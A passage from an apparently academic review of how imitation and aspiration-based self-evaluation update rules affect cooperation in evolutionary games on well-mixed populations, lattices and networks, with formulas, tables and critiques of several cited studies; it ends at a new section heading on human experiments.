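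If imitators copy only other imitators, they all end up defecting. The share of cooperators in the example is then 21%, close to the 20% that additivity predicts. So whether additivity holds depends on whom the imitators copy. In simulations that include mutation, *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019) likewise reports a positive nonlinear effect of introducing self-evaluators. The self-evaluators cooperated even when most imitators defected, which raised cooperation among the imitators.

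At q = 0.5, cooperation reaches 33% in the earlier set-up, where players use both rules, and 27% when players have fixed types and imitators can copy anyone. Fixed imitators never start cooperating on their own, and nearly nine in ten of them defect.

### When the rules themselves compete

Arefin then let update rules evolve along with strategies. Self-evaluation always beat imitation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the chicken game, the winner depended on the aspiration level and the amounts of greed and fear in the payoffs. When aspirations evolved as well, the population ended up using only one rule. Where that rule was self-evaluation, half the players cooperated, as happens when aspirations are too high for anyone to be satisfied.

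In the prisoner's dilemma, self-evaluators earn less than the imitators they live among. In the example with half of each type, imitators average 0.68 and self-evaluators 0.39, because imitators cooperate less often. If players copied the rule of whoever was earning more, imitation would spread until cooperation disappeared.

This holds beyond the prisoner's dilemma. The gap between the average payoffs of imitators and self-evaluators is

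(x_I − x_S)(π_C − π_D)

The formula for x_I implies that imitators cooperate more than the population as a whole when cooperation has the higher payoff, and less when defection does. The two factors therefore always have the same sign, so the gap is never negative. Once a shared well-mixed population has settled down, imitators do at least as well as self-evaluators in every two-player game of the kinds considered here.

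The ranking changes if each rule has a population to itself:

| Game | Average payoff, all imitators | Average payoff, all self-evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (b = 3, c = 1, A = 1) | 0 | 0.79 |
| Snowdrift, cost 2 (A = 2) | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| Snowdrift, cost 3 (A = 2) | 1.60 | 1.82 |

These figures match Arefin's pattern, in which self-evaluation does better than imitation in the prisoner's dilemma and either rule can do better in the snowdrift game. The aspiration level also matters, especially for strict players. With a shovelling cost of 2 and A = 2, strict self-evaluators who start with 90% shovelling are all content, so they keep their strategies and earn 2.97 on average, compared with 2.67 for the imitators.

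So in the prisoner's dilemma, a population does better with self-evaluation, but an individual who uses it among imitators does worse, which makes the choice of learning rule a social dilemma too. A claim that one rule outcompetes the other needs to specify whether the rules compete within one population or between separate ones. Selection between groups could favour self-evaluators, but selection within a well-mixed group should not, at least if it works through payoffs.

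### Getting past one half

Some mixtures do produce a cooperating majority in the prisoner's dilemma, and the interesting question is what they add to achieve it.

One addition is to let players expect different amounts from the two strategies, A_C when cooperating and A_D when defecting. Among self-evaluators alone, a margin A_D − A_C greater than the cost c was enough in the donation game under weak selection. Imitation makes this harder. Putting both aspiration levels into the combined equation and keeping only the terms of first order in β gives

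x ≈ ½ + (β/8q)[(R + S − T − P)/2 + q(A_D − A_C)]

as long as β is much smaller than q. With equal aspirations, the shortfall below one half is 1/q times as large as it is among pure self-evaluators. In the donation game, a cooperating majority requires

A_D − A_C > c/q

If half of the updates are imitations, defectors' expectations must therefore exceed cooperators' by at least twice the cost of cooperating. In the game with b = 3 and c = 1, this margin is 2, which equals each player's payoff from mutual cooperation. If types are fixed and imitators copy anyone, the required margin rises to (2 − q)c/q, which is three times the cost at q = 0.5. A margin this large is a strong assumption, although people may well be harder to satisfy when they are taking advantage of someone.

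Kroumi (2020), in *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, reaches a similar conclusion for players who imitate only when dissatisfied. Weak selection favours cooperation if defectors' aspiration level minus cooperators' exceeds a critical value, so cooperation benefits from higher aspirations among defectors and lower ones among cooperators. A well-mixed population is the worst case for cooperation.

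Another addition makes imitation run in one direction. In *Evolutionary Cooperation Dynamics with Mixed Strategy Updating*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) let each player use either self-evaluation or what they call super-rational imitation at each update. A super-rational imitator copies others only if its payoff falls short of an expected payoff, which the degree of super-rationality sets anywhere between the highest and the lowest payoff its strategy can bring. In one extreme case, cooperators expect the lowest payoff and so never copy anyone, while defectors expect the highest and copy cooperators. Wang and colleagues prove that under weak selection most players then cooperate, on average, whatever the game. If the roles are reversed, most defect.

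That the game makes no difference is a clue to where the result comes from. In the limit of very small β, the combined equation for their first case becomes

dx/dt = (1 − q)x(1 − x)/2 + q(½ − x)

which contains no payoffs. It gives 62% cooperators at q = 0.5 and 90% at q = 0.1. Defectors can become cooperators by imitation and cooperators cannot become defectors that way, so cooperation spreads like a habit that is easier to pick up than to drop. *Evolutionary cooperation dynamics*, which combines super-rational and ordinary imitation, also finds that cooperation gains when cooperators are super-rational and loses when defectors are.

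Wang and colleagues found that high aspirations support cooperation when cooperators have little super-rationality, and that low aspirations are better when they have a lot. This fits the pull towards random mixing, since high aspirations make self-evaluators switch more, which brings the share of cooperators closer to one half. That raises cooperation if it would otherwise be below one half and lowers it if above.

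Giving players better information does not help cooperation in a true social dilemma. Foster and colleagues mixed Moran imitators with introspective players in an eight-player public goods game. When the multiplier m exceeded the number of players, enough introspective players could lift average cooperation above one half. More were needed if the imitators responded more strongly to payoffs or the introspective players responded less strongly. When m was below the number of players, as in a true social dilemma, adding introspective players reduced cooperation.

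## Imitators and self-evaluators on lattices and networks

In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, self-evaluators can only add cooperators, because cooperation dies out among imitators alone. On a lattice, imitating cooperators survive in clusters when the temptation to defect is mild. Self-evaluators still restore cooperation where imitation has eliminated it, but they also damage these clusters.

### One self-evaluator among imitators

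Both effects appear in Hirofumi Takesue's model in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*. Players occupy a 100 × 100 lattice with eight neighbours each, play the weak prisoner's dilemma and add up their payoffs. Every player is either an imitator or a self-evaluator for the whole run. All players update at once, with K = 0.1 for both rules, and a self-evaluator's aspiration level is a total payoff of 8A.

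With A = 0.5 and b = 1.05, self-evaluators aspire to a payoff of 4. Suppose one of them defects in the middle of a cluster of cooperating imitators. It earns 8.4 and its neighbours earn 7 each, so any neighbour that compares itself with the defector copies it. Once the three neighbours along one side have done so, the defector earns only 5.25, while the cooperators on the far side still earn 7. An imitator in its position would copy any of those cooperators it compared itself with. The self-evaluator compares its payoff only with 4, so it keeps defecting until fewer than four of its neighbours cooperate, and by then much of the cluster around it has gone.

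Among defectors, the same player earns nothing and switches in almost every round, so it cooperates about half the time. Its cooperation hardly ever spreads, because a neighbouring imitator that exploits it earns 1.05 to its 0 and would copy it with a probability of about 1 in 36,000. In the well-mixed examples with β = 1, a defecting imitator who compared payoffs with a cooperator copied it 27% of the time, which is how self-evaluators raised cooperation among the imitators there. When players respond as sharply as Takesue's do, imitators copy the self-evaluators' defection but rarely their cooperation.

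### The worst share of self-evaluators

Xu, Li and colleagues (2017) mixed imitators and self-evaluators in a public goods game on a structured population (*Cooperation guided by the coexistence of imitation dynamics and aspiration dynamics*). Cooperation was lowest when a moderate share of players were self-evaluators.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that imitators on their own keep 60% cooperation, that their clusters collapse completely once a fifth of the population are self-evaluators, and that 40% of self-evaluators cooperate whatever the others do. Cooperation is then 60% at q = 0, 8% at q = 0.2, 20% at q = 0.5 and 40% at q = 1. It falls early because a few self-evaluators are enough to break the clusters, and then rises only in proportion to q.

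Takesue ran four simulations per setting, each with 10,000 rounds followed by a measuring period of 2,000. At A = 0.5 and with little mutation, cooperation fell at intermediate q, to below the q-weighted average of the two pure populations. Both groups lost cooperators, but the imitators lost more.

Random mutation harms clusters similarly, and the two kinds of damage add up. At b = 1.05 and q below about 0.2, the more often players mutated, the fewer self-evaluators it took to suppress cooperation. Mutation had little effect on populations made up mostly of self-evaluators, because defectors who meet only defectors become dissatisfied and start cooperating again. When a tenth of players mutated in each round, mutation alone destroyed most of the imitators' cooperation. Self-evaluators could then do little further harm, and the mixed population did about as well as the weighted average.

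### Close to the point where clusters fail

Amaral and Javarone (2018), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, measured for which payoffs the damage occurs. They call their two types imitators and innovators. The innovators have no aspiration level and follow the introspective rule. The design otherwise resembles Takesue's, with fixed types, K = 0.1, summed payoffs, 10,000 players and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at the start. It differs in that players update one at a time and have four neighbours on the square lattice. Each result averages 10 to 50 runs.

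In a well-mixed population, introspective players raise cooperation whenever b is above 1. At b = 1.05, Amaral and Javarone's equation gives no cooperators if all players imitate, 42% if half do and the rest are introspective, and 44% if all are introspective.

On the square lattice, mixed populations cooperated less than both pure populations for b between 0.8 and 1.04. Cooperators die out among pure imitators at the upper limit. Most of this range lies below b = 1, where defecting against a cooperator has no advantage and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Within the prisoner's dilemma, mixing therefore lowered cooperation below that of both pure populations only for b between 1 and 1.04. Above 1.04, pure imitators don't cooperate, and cooperation was highest when everyone was introspective.

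On a triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the harmful range of b ran from 0.95 to 1.25. Cooperation among pure imitators also lasts until about b = 1.25 there, so the harm extends about as far as network reciprocity does. Random and scale-free networks with an average of 2.7 links per player showed the same drop in cooperation near b = 1.

The introspective rule explains why such players are so harmful near the threshold. With b = 1.04, a player with n cooperating neighbours gains 0.04n by defecting, and so defects with these probabilities:

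| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an introspective player defects | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Introspective players therefore defect most inside a cluster, where defection does the most harm, and cooperate most among defectors, where cooperation helps least. Neighboring imitators copy their defection. At b = 1, where an introspective player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the number of defecting imitators rose steeply as introspective players replaced imitators, and peaked when introspective players made up a fifth of the population. Snapshots of the lattice show the clusters gradually dissolving as that share grows.

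Mixing two update rules doesn't always produce such a dip. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, recount a theorem about two copying rules. Under one, a random player drops its strategy and takes over that of a neighbour, favouring neighbours with high payoffs. Under the other, a player with a high payoff passes its strategy to a random neighbour. If a fraction δ of the updates follow the first rule, selection on a network where everyone has k links favours cooperation in the donation game when

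b/c > k/δ

With four links, the benefit must exceed 4 times the cost at δ = 1, 8 times at δ = 0.5 and 16 times at δ = 0.25. Cooperation gets steadily harder as the second rule becomes more common, so no intermediate mixture is the worst for it. A dip in cooperation at intermediate mixtures requires both pure populations to sustain it, each in a way that the other rule disrupts.

### Self-evaluators who are easily satisfied

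The positive effect Takesue reported depended on a low aspiration level and frequent mutation. With A = 0.1 and a tenth of players mutating each round, cooperation in mixed populations often exceeded the weighted average by more than ten percentage points.

At A = 0.1 a self-evaluator's aspiration is a total payoff of only 0.8. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour switches strategy 12% of the time, and one with two switches about once in 160,000 rounds. Takesue explains the effect by the fact that such players are dependable partners for neighbouring imitators. Imitators can then benefit from cooperating too. At a high aspiration level, self-evaluators also cooperate about half the time, but they switch too often for anyone to rely on them.

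Easily satisfied players stick with defection just as firmly, however, because a defector with two cooperating neighbours is also content. Such players therefore mostly do whatever mutation last made them do, and mutation picks cooperation half the time. This is the same pull towards random mixing as in a well-mixed population, except that here the random choices last long enough for neighbours to benefit from them. Without mutation, the starting mix would largely determine what players do, as it does at low aspiration levels under win-stay-lose-learn.

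The gain is also relative to a low baseline, because frequent mutation had already greatly reduced cooperation among the imitators. Low aspirations restored some of it. When mutation is rare and b is close to 1, a population of imitators alone can cooperate more.

### Comparing the results

Xianjia Wang, Cuiling Gu and colleagues (2019) covered the widest range of games in *Evolutionary game dynamics of combining the imitation and aspiration-driven update rules*. In both the prisoner's dilemma and coexistence games, self-evaluation raised cooperation in well-mixed populations but lowered it in structured ones. It also lowered cooperation in a model with randomly matched players.

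| Study | Game | Structure | Effect of adding self-evaluators or introspective players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Public goods game | Structured | Cooperation lowest at a moderate share |
| Amaral and Javarone | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Well-mixed | Cooperation rises |
| Amaral and Javarone | Weak prisoner's dilemma, b up to 1.04 | Square lattice | Cooperation lowest in mixed populations |
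| Amaral and Javarone | Weak prisoner's dilemma, b above 1.04 | Square lattice | Cooperation highest with introspective players only |
| Amaral and Javarone | Snowdrift | Square lattice | Small gains and losses against the weighted average |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, coexistence games | Well-mixed | Cooperation rises |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, coexistence games | Structured or randomly matched | Cooperation falls |
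| Takesue | Weak prisoner's dilemma, A = 0.5, little mutation | Square lattice, eight neighbours | Cooperation drops at intermediate shares |
| Takesue | Weak prisoner's dilemma, A = 0.1, frequent mutation | Square lattice, eight neighbours | Cooperation above the weighted average |

In most of these prisoner's dilemma results, self-evaluators lower cooperation where clusters keep it above the level that self-evaluators reach by themselves, and raise it elsewhere. Which effect occurs on a given lattice depends mainly on b. It also depends on the noise level, which neither Takesue nor Amaral and Javarone varied. Clusters on the square lattice tolerate a much smaller b at K = 0.1 than near K = 0.32, where it would probably take more self-evaluators to break them. The updating scheme seems to matter less, since the dip appeared both in Takesue's model, where players updated all at once, and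 in Amaral and Javarone's, where they updated one at a time.

The random-matching result is harder to explain, because players who keep changing partners cannot form lasting clusters. If cooperation died out among imitators in that model, as it does in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, self-evaluation could not lower it further. Some other feature of the matching must therefore sustain cooperation among the imitators.

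In the snowdrift game, the effect of adding self-evaluators should depend more on r than on population structure. Under weak selection, imitators cooperate less than self-evaluators at r = 0.6 and far more at r = 0.2, with or without a network. Adding self-evaluators should therefore raise cooperation at r = 0.6 and lower it at r = 0.2. Self-evaluation can help in well-mixed populations and harm in structured ones for some coexistence games, but this is unlikely to hold for all of them. Amaral and Javarone's results for the snowdrift game, which show small deviations in both directions, are closer to what the formulas suggest.

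Wang, Gu and colleagues found the reverse pattern in coordination games, where the best reply is to do what the other player does. Self-evaluation lowered cooperation in well-mixed populations and raised it in structured ones. Yet in some coordination games on the square lattice, Amaral and Javarone found cooperation up to 80 percentage points below the weighted average when a fifth of the players were introspective. Both kinds of behavior are called "innovation", but results for one don't carry over to the other. An introspective player surrounded by defectors defects because cooperating would earn less, while a self-evaluator there may be dissatisfied and try cooperating.

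On networks where some players have many more links than others, it may also matter who relies on their own experience. In Wang (2026), *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, all players imitate, but they differ in how much weight they give their own payoff relative to those of the neighbours they consult. A heavier weight makes a player more likely to keep their present strategy. On scale-free networks, cooperation in the donation game spread at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio when the best-connected players had the heaviest weights. The opposite arrangement made cooperation harder, except when the average weight was low, when it helped slightly. On networks where everyone has the same number of links, the arrangement made no difference. These results are for weak selection, and no player in the model has an aspiration level. Still, they suggest that simulations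 which place imitators and self-evaluators at random on a scale-free network test only one of many possible arrangements.

### When players can change their rule

Xu and colleagues also let players adjust their update rule along with their strategy. The whole population ended up using either imitation or self-evaluation, and the final level of cooperation depended on which one. Self-evaluation spread to the whole population most often at a moderate aspiration level and a suitable multiplier.

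Self-evaluation can have a good chance of becoming the only rule left. This is more interesting than the fact that one rule ends up alone. If players can only copy rules that others are using, chance will eventually remove one of them from any finite population. In a well-mixed population containing both, imitators always earn at least as much as self-evaluators, but this result depends on everyone meeting the same mixture of opponents. On a network, players who copy a neighbour's rule end up next to others who use it, and regions with different rules compete at their borders.

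Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018), in *Imitate or innovate*, studied competition between Fermi imitators and introspective players in the snowdrift game on a square lattice. A player can adopt a neighbour's rule, with the Fermi probability for their two payoffs, independently of any change in strategy. Imitation took over when T was close to 1, and introspection took over in most of the other games. These outcomes closely matched which rule gives the higher average payoff when the whole population uses it. So comparing separate populations, which was misleading for a well-mixed population, predicts the winning rule well on a lattice.

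Introspective players do well because they settle into a checkerboard, in which each defector has four cooperating neighbours and each cooperator has four defecting ones. The average payoff per game is then (S + T)/2, compared with 1 under full cooperation. In the rescaled snowdrift game, S + T = 2 for every r, so the two averages are equal, although only half of the players in the checkerboard cooperate. With S = 0.8, which Danku and colleagues use in several examples, the checkerboard's average payoff is 0.975 at T = 1.15 and 1.35 at T = 1.9.

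Higher noise shrank the region where imitation wins. Danku and colleagues explain that errors in imitation always damage a solid block of cooperators, whereas errors hardly affect the alternating pattern.

They then charged introspective players a cost of 0.1, since working out what the other strategy would earn takes effort. Imitation gained ground, but not evenly. With S = 0.8, the winner changed three times as the temptation rose:

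| T | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Imitation | Cooperating imitators support each other and earn a lot |
| 1.45 | Introspection | Imitators cooperate less, and their defectors don't yet earn much |
| 1.7 | Imitation | Defecting imitators earn more and still have many cooperators to exploit |
| 1.9 | Introspection | Defecting imitators have used up most of their own cooperators |

Danku and colleagues left out the prisoner's dilemma because everyone in their model soon defects there. Payoffs then differ only by the costs of the rules, so the rule with the lower cost wins, or chance decides. Self-evaluators would not settle into mutual defection unless its payoff satisfied them, so the competition that Xu and colleagues studied can continue in the prisoner's dilemma.

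Rules can also change without competition for payoffs. *The effects of aspiration under multiple strategy updating rules on cooperation* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2021) models a prisoner's dilemma in which imitators and self-evaluators can turn into one another at the end of each generation. The proportions of the two groups and the rate at which individuals switched rules strongly stabilised cooperation, and lower aspiration levels raised cooperation somewhat. A steady flow between the groups keeps either rule from disappearing, which may account for the stability. The effect of low aspirations agrees with Takesue's result.

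A newer study, *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), drops self-evaluation and lets three imitation rules compete. Each player belongs to several overlapping groups, and each group plays a public goods game. To imitate, a player picks one of its groups, then a member of that group, and copies that member's behaviour and rule. Under the individual-based rule, the player picks a group at random and favours high earners within it. Under the group-based rule, it favours groups with a high average payoff and picks a member at random. The third rule favours both high-payoff groups and high earners within them. Players occasionally adopt a random behaviour and rule instead.

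The group-based rule favoured cooperation most in all 24 real networks tested, which had 31 to 510 people and included co-authors, political collaborators and email contacts. In five political networks, the multiplier needed to make cooperation the more common behaviour, divided by the average group size, averaged 0.10 under the group-based rule, 0.85 under the combined rule and 1.21 under the individual-based rule. A value above 1 means that most players contribute only when they get back roughly all of their own contribution, so copying successful individuals did not solve the dilemma in those networks.

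When the three rules competed, cooperators used the group-based rule most often and defectors tended to avoid it. Wang, Yi and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, since the rule in turn favours cooperation. The effect can be modest. In a co-authorship network of historians, cooperators using the group-based rule made up 15.1% of the population, compared with 12.8% for those using the individual-based rule and 12.7% for those using the combined rule. Chance alone would put 16.7% in each of the six combinations of behaviour and rule. Cooperators remained a minority, at about 41% of the population, even though they favoured the rule that helps them most.

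## Aspiration inside the Fermi formula

Aspiration can also enter the copying probability itself. In *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* (Wang, Yu and Lu, 2026), every player has a score that depends on how its past payoffs compared with its aspiration level. Players weigh these scores together with payoffs when they decide whether to copy a neighbour. Unlike in win-stay-lose-learn, satisfied players consider copying a neighbour as often as dissatisfied ones.

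### A score added to the payoff

Players on a 200 × 200 lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and add up their payoffs. Each has a score E, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every round by the Bush–Mosteller formula, with E in the place of the probability of cooperating, p. Here A is the total payoff a player aspires to. Player i then looks at a random neighbour j and copies it with probability

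1 / (1 + exp[(P_i − P_j + δ(E_i − E_j))/K])

with K = 0.5. At δ = 0 this is the ordinary Fermi rule. At δ = 1, a lead of 1 in the score counts as much as a lead of 1 in payoff, which is what a cooperator gains from one more cooperating neighbour.

Unlike this formula, the published one has a minus sign in front of the payoff difference but none in front of the score difference, so players would prefer to copy neighbours who earn less. At δ = 0 and b = 1.1, a defector earning 1.1 beside a lone cooperator earning 0 would copy the cooperator with probability 0.90, compared with 0.10 under the standard rule, and cooperation would take over in a well-mixed population. But Wang and colleagues report that cooperators quickly disappear at δ = 0 even when b is low, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Checking the code they published with the article would settle the question.

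The range of δ is also inconsistent. They define δ as between 0 and 1, but the highest cooperation they describe is at δ = 4, which they chose to put the score on the same scale as the payoffs. At that value, a full lead in the score counts as much as the total payoff a cooperator gets from four cooperating neighbours.

### What the simulations found

The results are averages over 20 runs of 10,000 Monte Carlo steps each. With A = 2 and sensitivity h = 2, a larger δ raised both cooperation and the value of b at which cooperators die out. At b = 1.1, the share of cooperators first fell and then recovered, and the recovery was faster and went further when δ was larger. In the final state, cooperators formed many small, compact clusters.

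The tests of sensitivity and aspiration used a fixed δ of 1. Cooperation rose with sensitivity up to a point, but when b was large, very high sensitivity reduced it. Cooperation fell steadily as the aspiration level rose, and higher sensitivity made up for only part of that loss. Small changes in the noise K made little difference, but large ones disrupted cooperation. Lattice size, from 50 to 300 players a side, made no difference. Wang and colleagues ran the noise and size checks at δ = 0.2, though, so the checks are weak evidence that the much larger effects at δ = 4 are robust.

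### Who gets a high score

If b = 1.1, A = 2, h = 2 and every player starts with a score of E = 0.5, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3. Its stimulus is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, so its score rises to 0.98. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.3 and is even more satisfied, with a stimulus of 0.99, but its score falls to 0.01. A defector with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1.1, well below its aspiration of 2, and its score rises to 0.97.

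| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperator's score after one round | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| Defector's payoff | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Defector's score after one round | above 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

Wang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of performance that rises when a player reaches the aspiration level and falls when the player doesn't. Their formula does this for cooperators, but a defector's score falls when the defector reaches the aspiration level and rises otherwise.

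This happens because the formula comes from the work of Ezaki and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite for their parameter values, and there the same quantity is a Bush–Mosteller learner's own probability of cooperating. It makes sense for that probability to rise when defection disappoints, because the player should then try cooperating. When the quantity is used as a score, a defector who earns nothing scores near 1. Its neighbours become more willing to copy its defection, and its disappointment keeps it defecting by making it less willing to copy anyone else.

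The signal can still be useful when it governs the player's own behaviour. In *Defensive withdrawal or benefit radiation* (2025), Bush–Mosteller learning determines how readily a player takes part in a public goods game. Cooperation in that model was highest when the aspiration level equalled the most a cooperator could earn, whereas in Wang and colleagues' model it was highest when aspirations were low.

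### How much of the gain is built in

The scores help cooperators in some places on the lattice and hurt them in others. The next table gives the probability of copying in four typical encounters, using the scores above.

| Encounter | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator copies a lone defector inside its cluster | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Cooperator with three cooperating neighbours copies a defector with three | 0.65 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
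| Defector copies the cooperator it faces on the flat side of a cluster | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Defector copies the cooperator it faces at a corner | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Inside a cluster, defectors are satisfied, so their scores are close to 0 and they pose almost no threat. At the corners, the defectors outside are dissatisfied and have high scores, which slows the cluster's growth. The protection inside is probably the larger effect, since cooperation rose in the simulations, and it would help explain why the surviving clusters are compact.

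This protection comes from the asymmetry in the formula. If success raised everybody's score, as Wang and colleagues describe, the satisfied defector with three cooperating neighbours would score 0.99 instead of 0.01, and the cooperator next to it would score 0.98. The two scores would cancel, so the cooperator would copy the defector about as often as under the ordinary Fermi rule. Along the flat side, the dissatisfied defector's score would drop to 0.03, which would help the cooperators facing it, but they already win that comparison 98% of the time.

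So a player with a good payoff gets a high or a low score depending on which strategy earned it. That is close to a subsidy for cooperation, and at low aspiration levels it becomes one. If A = 0, nobody is ever dissatisfied. With h = 2, any cooperator with a cooperating neighbour has a score near 1 within a round or two, and any defector with a cooperating neighbour has a score near 0. Players then compare themselves almost as if every cooperator received an extra δ on top of its payoff, or δ/4 per game. Cooperation beats defection against every kind of opponent once

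δ > 4(b − 1)

which is 0.4 at b = 1.1. Above that value the players are still in a prisoner's dilemma as far as their payoffs go, but what they compare when they imitate no longer has the structure of one. At δ = 4 this is true for every b below 2.

If A is higher than anything a player can earn, everyone is dissatisfied, so cooperators' scores fall to 0 and defectors' rise to 1. The formula then favours defectors instead of cooperators, which fits the steady fall in cooperation as aspirations rise. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to cooperators who cannot meet a high standard, but that is only half of the explanation, because defectors who miss the standard score higher as a result. They also say that high sensitivity backfires at large b because satisfied defectors are evaluated too favourably, but this contradicts the formula, in which satisfaction lowers a defector's score.

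A simulation could separate the effect of the subsidy from that of the learning by giving every cooperator a fixed score of 1 and every defector a fixed score of 0. If cooperation were about the same, the aspiration level would be contributing little to it. Lu and Dai (2023), in *Success-rate-driven strategy updating enhances cooperation in social dilemmas*, had earlier added a player's success rate to the payoff in the Fermi rule. The same question applies to their rule, and the answer depends on whether defectors' successes count in full.

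Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, explicitly build a score for cooperation into the reward. Their players use Q-learning rather than imitation, so they estimate the long-run value of each action from the rewards it brings. A player's reputation, between 0 and 100, goes up by 1 when the player cooperates and down by 1 when the player defects, regardless of payoff. The reward is a weighted average of payoff and reputation, each divided by its maximum (4b and 100). Cooperation rose with the weight on reputation except when players learned extremely slowly or valued the distant future almost as much as the present.

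Away from the two limits, cooperating once instead of defecting leaves a player's reputation 2 points higher in every later round, which adds 0.02 a round before weighting. With a discount factor of 0.6, this adds up to 0.02/(1 − 0.6) = 0.05. Defecting among four cooperators at b = 1.05 gains 0.2 in payoff once, or 0.048 after division by 4b. By this estimate, cooperation is the better choice even among four cooperators when reputation has a weight above about 0.49. In Du and colleagues' snapshots for these values, cooperators stay scattered at a weight of 0, form growing clusters with pockets of defectors at 0.5, and cover nearly the whole lattice at 1, where payoffs no longer count.

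Players unsurprisingly cooperate when they are rewarded for it. A model with such a reward can show how large the reward must be and how that size depends on the speed of learning. The δ in Wang and colleagues' score could be read as the size of such a reward if the score did not also reward disappointed defectors.

### Noise that depends on aspiration

A modeller can let aspiration change the noise K in the exponent's denominator instead of adding a term to the exponent. *Willingness intensity and co-evolution of decision rationality depending on aspiration enhance cooperation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this in a public goods game on a 100 × 100 lattice. Each player forms a group with its four neighbours and aspires to a payoff of 5A. After each round, a player's own K rises by 0.05 if its payoff exceeded that level and falls by 0.05 if it fell short, staying between 0 and 2. The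 idea is that people think harder about their payoffs when they keep failing and become careless when they succeed.

A second quantity, the willingness to change, multiplies the whole switching probability. It equals tanh(5A − P_i), with a minimum of 0, so satisfied players never switch. Two figure captions give the minimum as 0.1, which would let them switch occasionally. Lu and colleagues tried this with both Fermi imitation (using the standard sign) and self-evaluation.

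For self-evaluators with a multiplier of m = 6, cooperation was 65% at A = 0.3, 76% at A = 0.5, 92% at A = 0.7 and 51% at A = 0.9. Raising m to 7 restored a high level at A = 0.9. Both the drop and the recovery follow from whether a cooperator with one defecting neighbour is satisfied. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns m(n + 1)/5 − 1, so one defecting neighbour leaves it with 3.8 at m = 6. This is above the aspiration of 3.5 at A = 0.7 but below the aspiration of 4.5 at A = 0.9. At m = 7 it earns 4.6 and is satisfied again.

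The same arithmetic explains why a higher multiplier sometimes reduces cooperation, which Lu and colleagues call counter-intuitive. At A = 0.5 the aspiration is 2.5. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.4 at m = 6 and keeps trying to change, but at m = 7 it earns 2.8 and is satisfied with defecting. No cooperator's payoff crosses 2.5 as m rises from 6 to 7.

These conditions favor cooperation. Both multipliers exceed the group size of five, so a player gets back more than it contributes even if no one else contributes. In Foster and colleagues' well-mixed groups, self-evaluators also reached majority cooperation when the multiplier exceeded the group size, without any change in noise.

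Changing K does have an effect of its own: it makes contented players slow to react. Consider a cooperator at m = 6 and A = 0.9 whose neighbours have all cooperated for so long that its K has reached 2. When one neighbour defects, the cooperator's payoff drops to 3.8 and its willingness to change is tanh(0.7) ≈ 0.60. A self-evaluator would switch with that probability if its K were near 0, but with K = 2 the probability is 0.35. An imitator that compares itself with a defector earning 4.8 copies it with probability 0.38 instead of 0.60. Past success therefore slows a cluster's reaction to defection, but this protection disappears if the disappointment lasts, since K falls to 0 after 40 bad rounds.

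Lu and colleagues report that both update rules produced more cooperation with changing noise and the willingness to change than without them. But their comparison removes both mechanisms together, so it can't show how much the noise contributed. The willingness to change stops satisfied players from switching, which by itself raises cooperation in the win-stay-lose-learn models. Self-evaluation did better than imitation at low aspirations and worse at high ones. When players could also adopt a neighbour's update rule, imitation took over almost completely at A = 0.5, self-evaluation did the same at A = 0.7, and both survived at A = 0.6.

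Noise can also vary between players without any aspiration level. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, let each player's noise evolve along with its strategy on several lattices. In the model of Couto and colleagues, players inherit their sensitivity to payoffs. In some games where the best reply is to match the other player, the population split into groups with different sensitivities. Selection can thus produce the mixture of careful and careless players that Lu and colleagues obtain from satisfaction and disappointment.

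### The snowdrift game

No published model seems to add a learned score to the Fermi exponent in the snowdrift game. The nearest recent work, Yang and Yang's *Evolutionary analysis of multi-player snowdrift game with cost sharing* (2026), studies groups in which all players share the cost once the drift is cleared. Both the cost sharing and the players' hybrid of the aspiration and Fermi rules raised the average share of cooperators. Cost sharing reduces the advantage of defecting, so part of the gain comes from a game in which cooperation is easier.

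Wang and colleagues' score should suit the snowdrift game better than the prisoner's dilemma. With r = 0.5 and the rescaled payoffs, a cooperator earns at least 2 even among four defectors, so at A = 2 no cooperator's score falls. Defectors with two or more cooperating neighbours earn at least 3, and their scores drop towards 0. Under ordinary imitation, the gaps between the thin branches of cooperators stay open. At K = 0.5, a defector who earns 4.5 in such a gap copies a cooperator who earns 3.5 with probability 0.12. With scores that start from 0.5, the probability after one round is 0.50 at δ = 1 and above 0.99 at δ = 4, so the gaps would fill in. This would also be an effect of the subsidy, so full cooperation would not prove that aspirations matter.

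## Whether people copy better-paid neighbours

The Fermi rule assumes that people notice what their neighbours earn and tend to copy those who earn more. Experimenters can check this by linking people in a virtual network, paying them real money and recording every choice.

### Fixed and reshuffled neighbours

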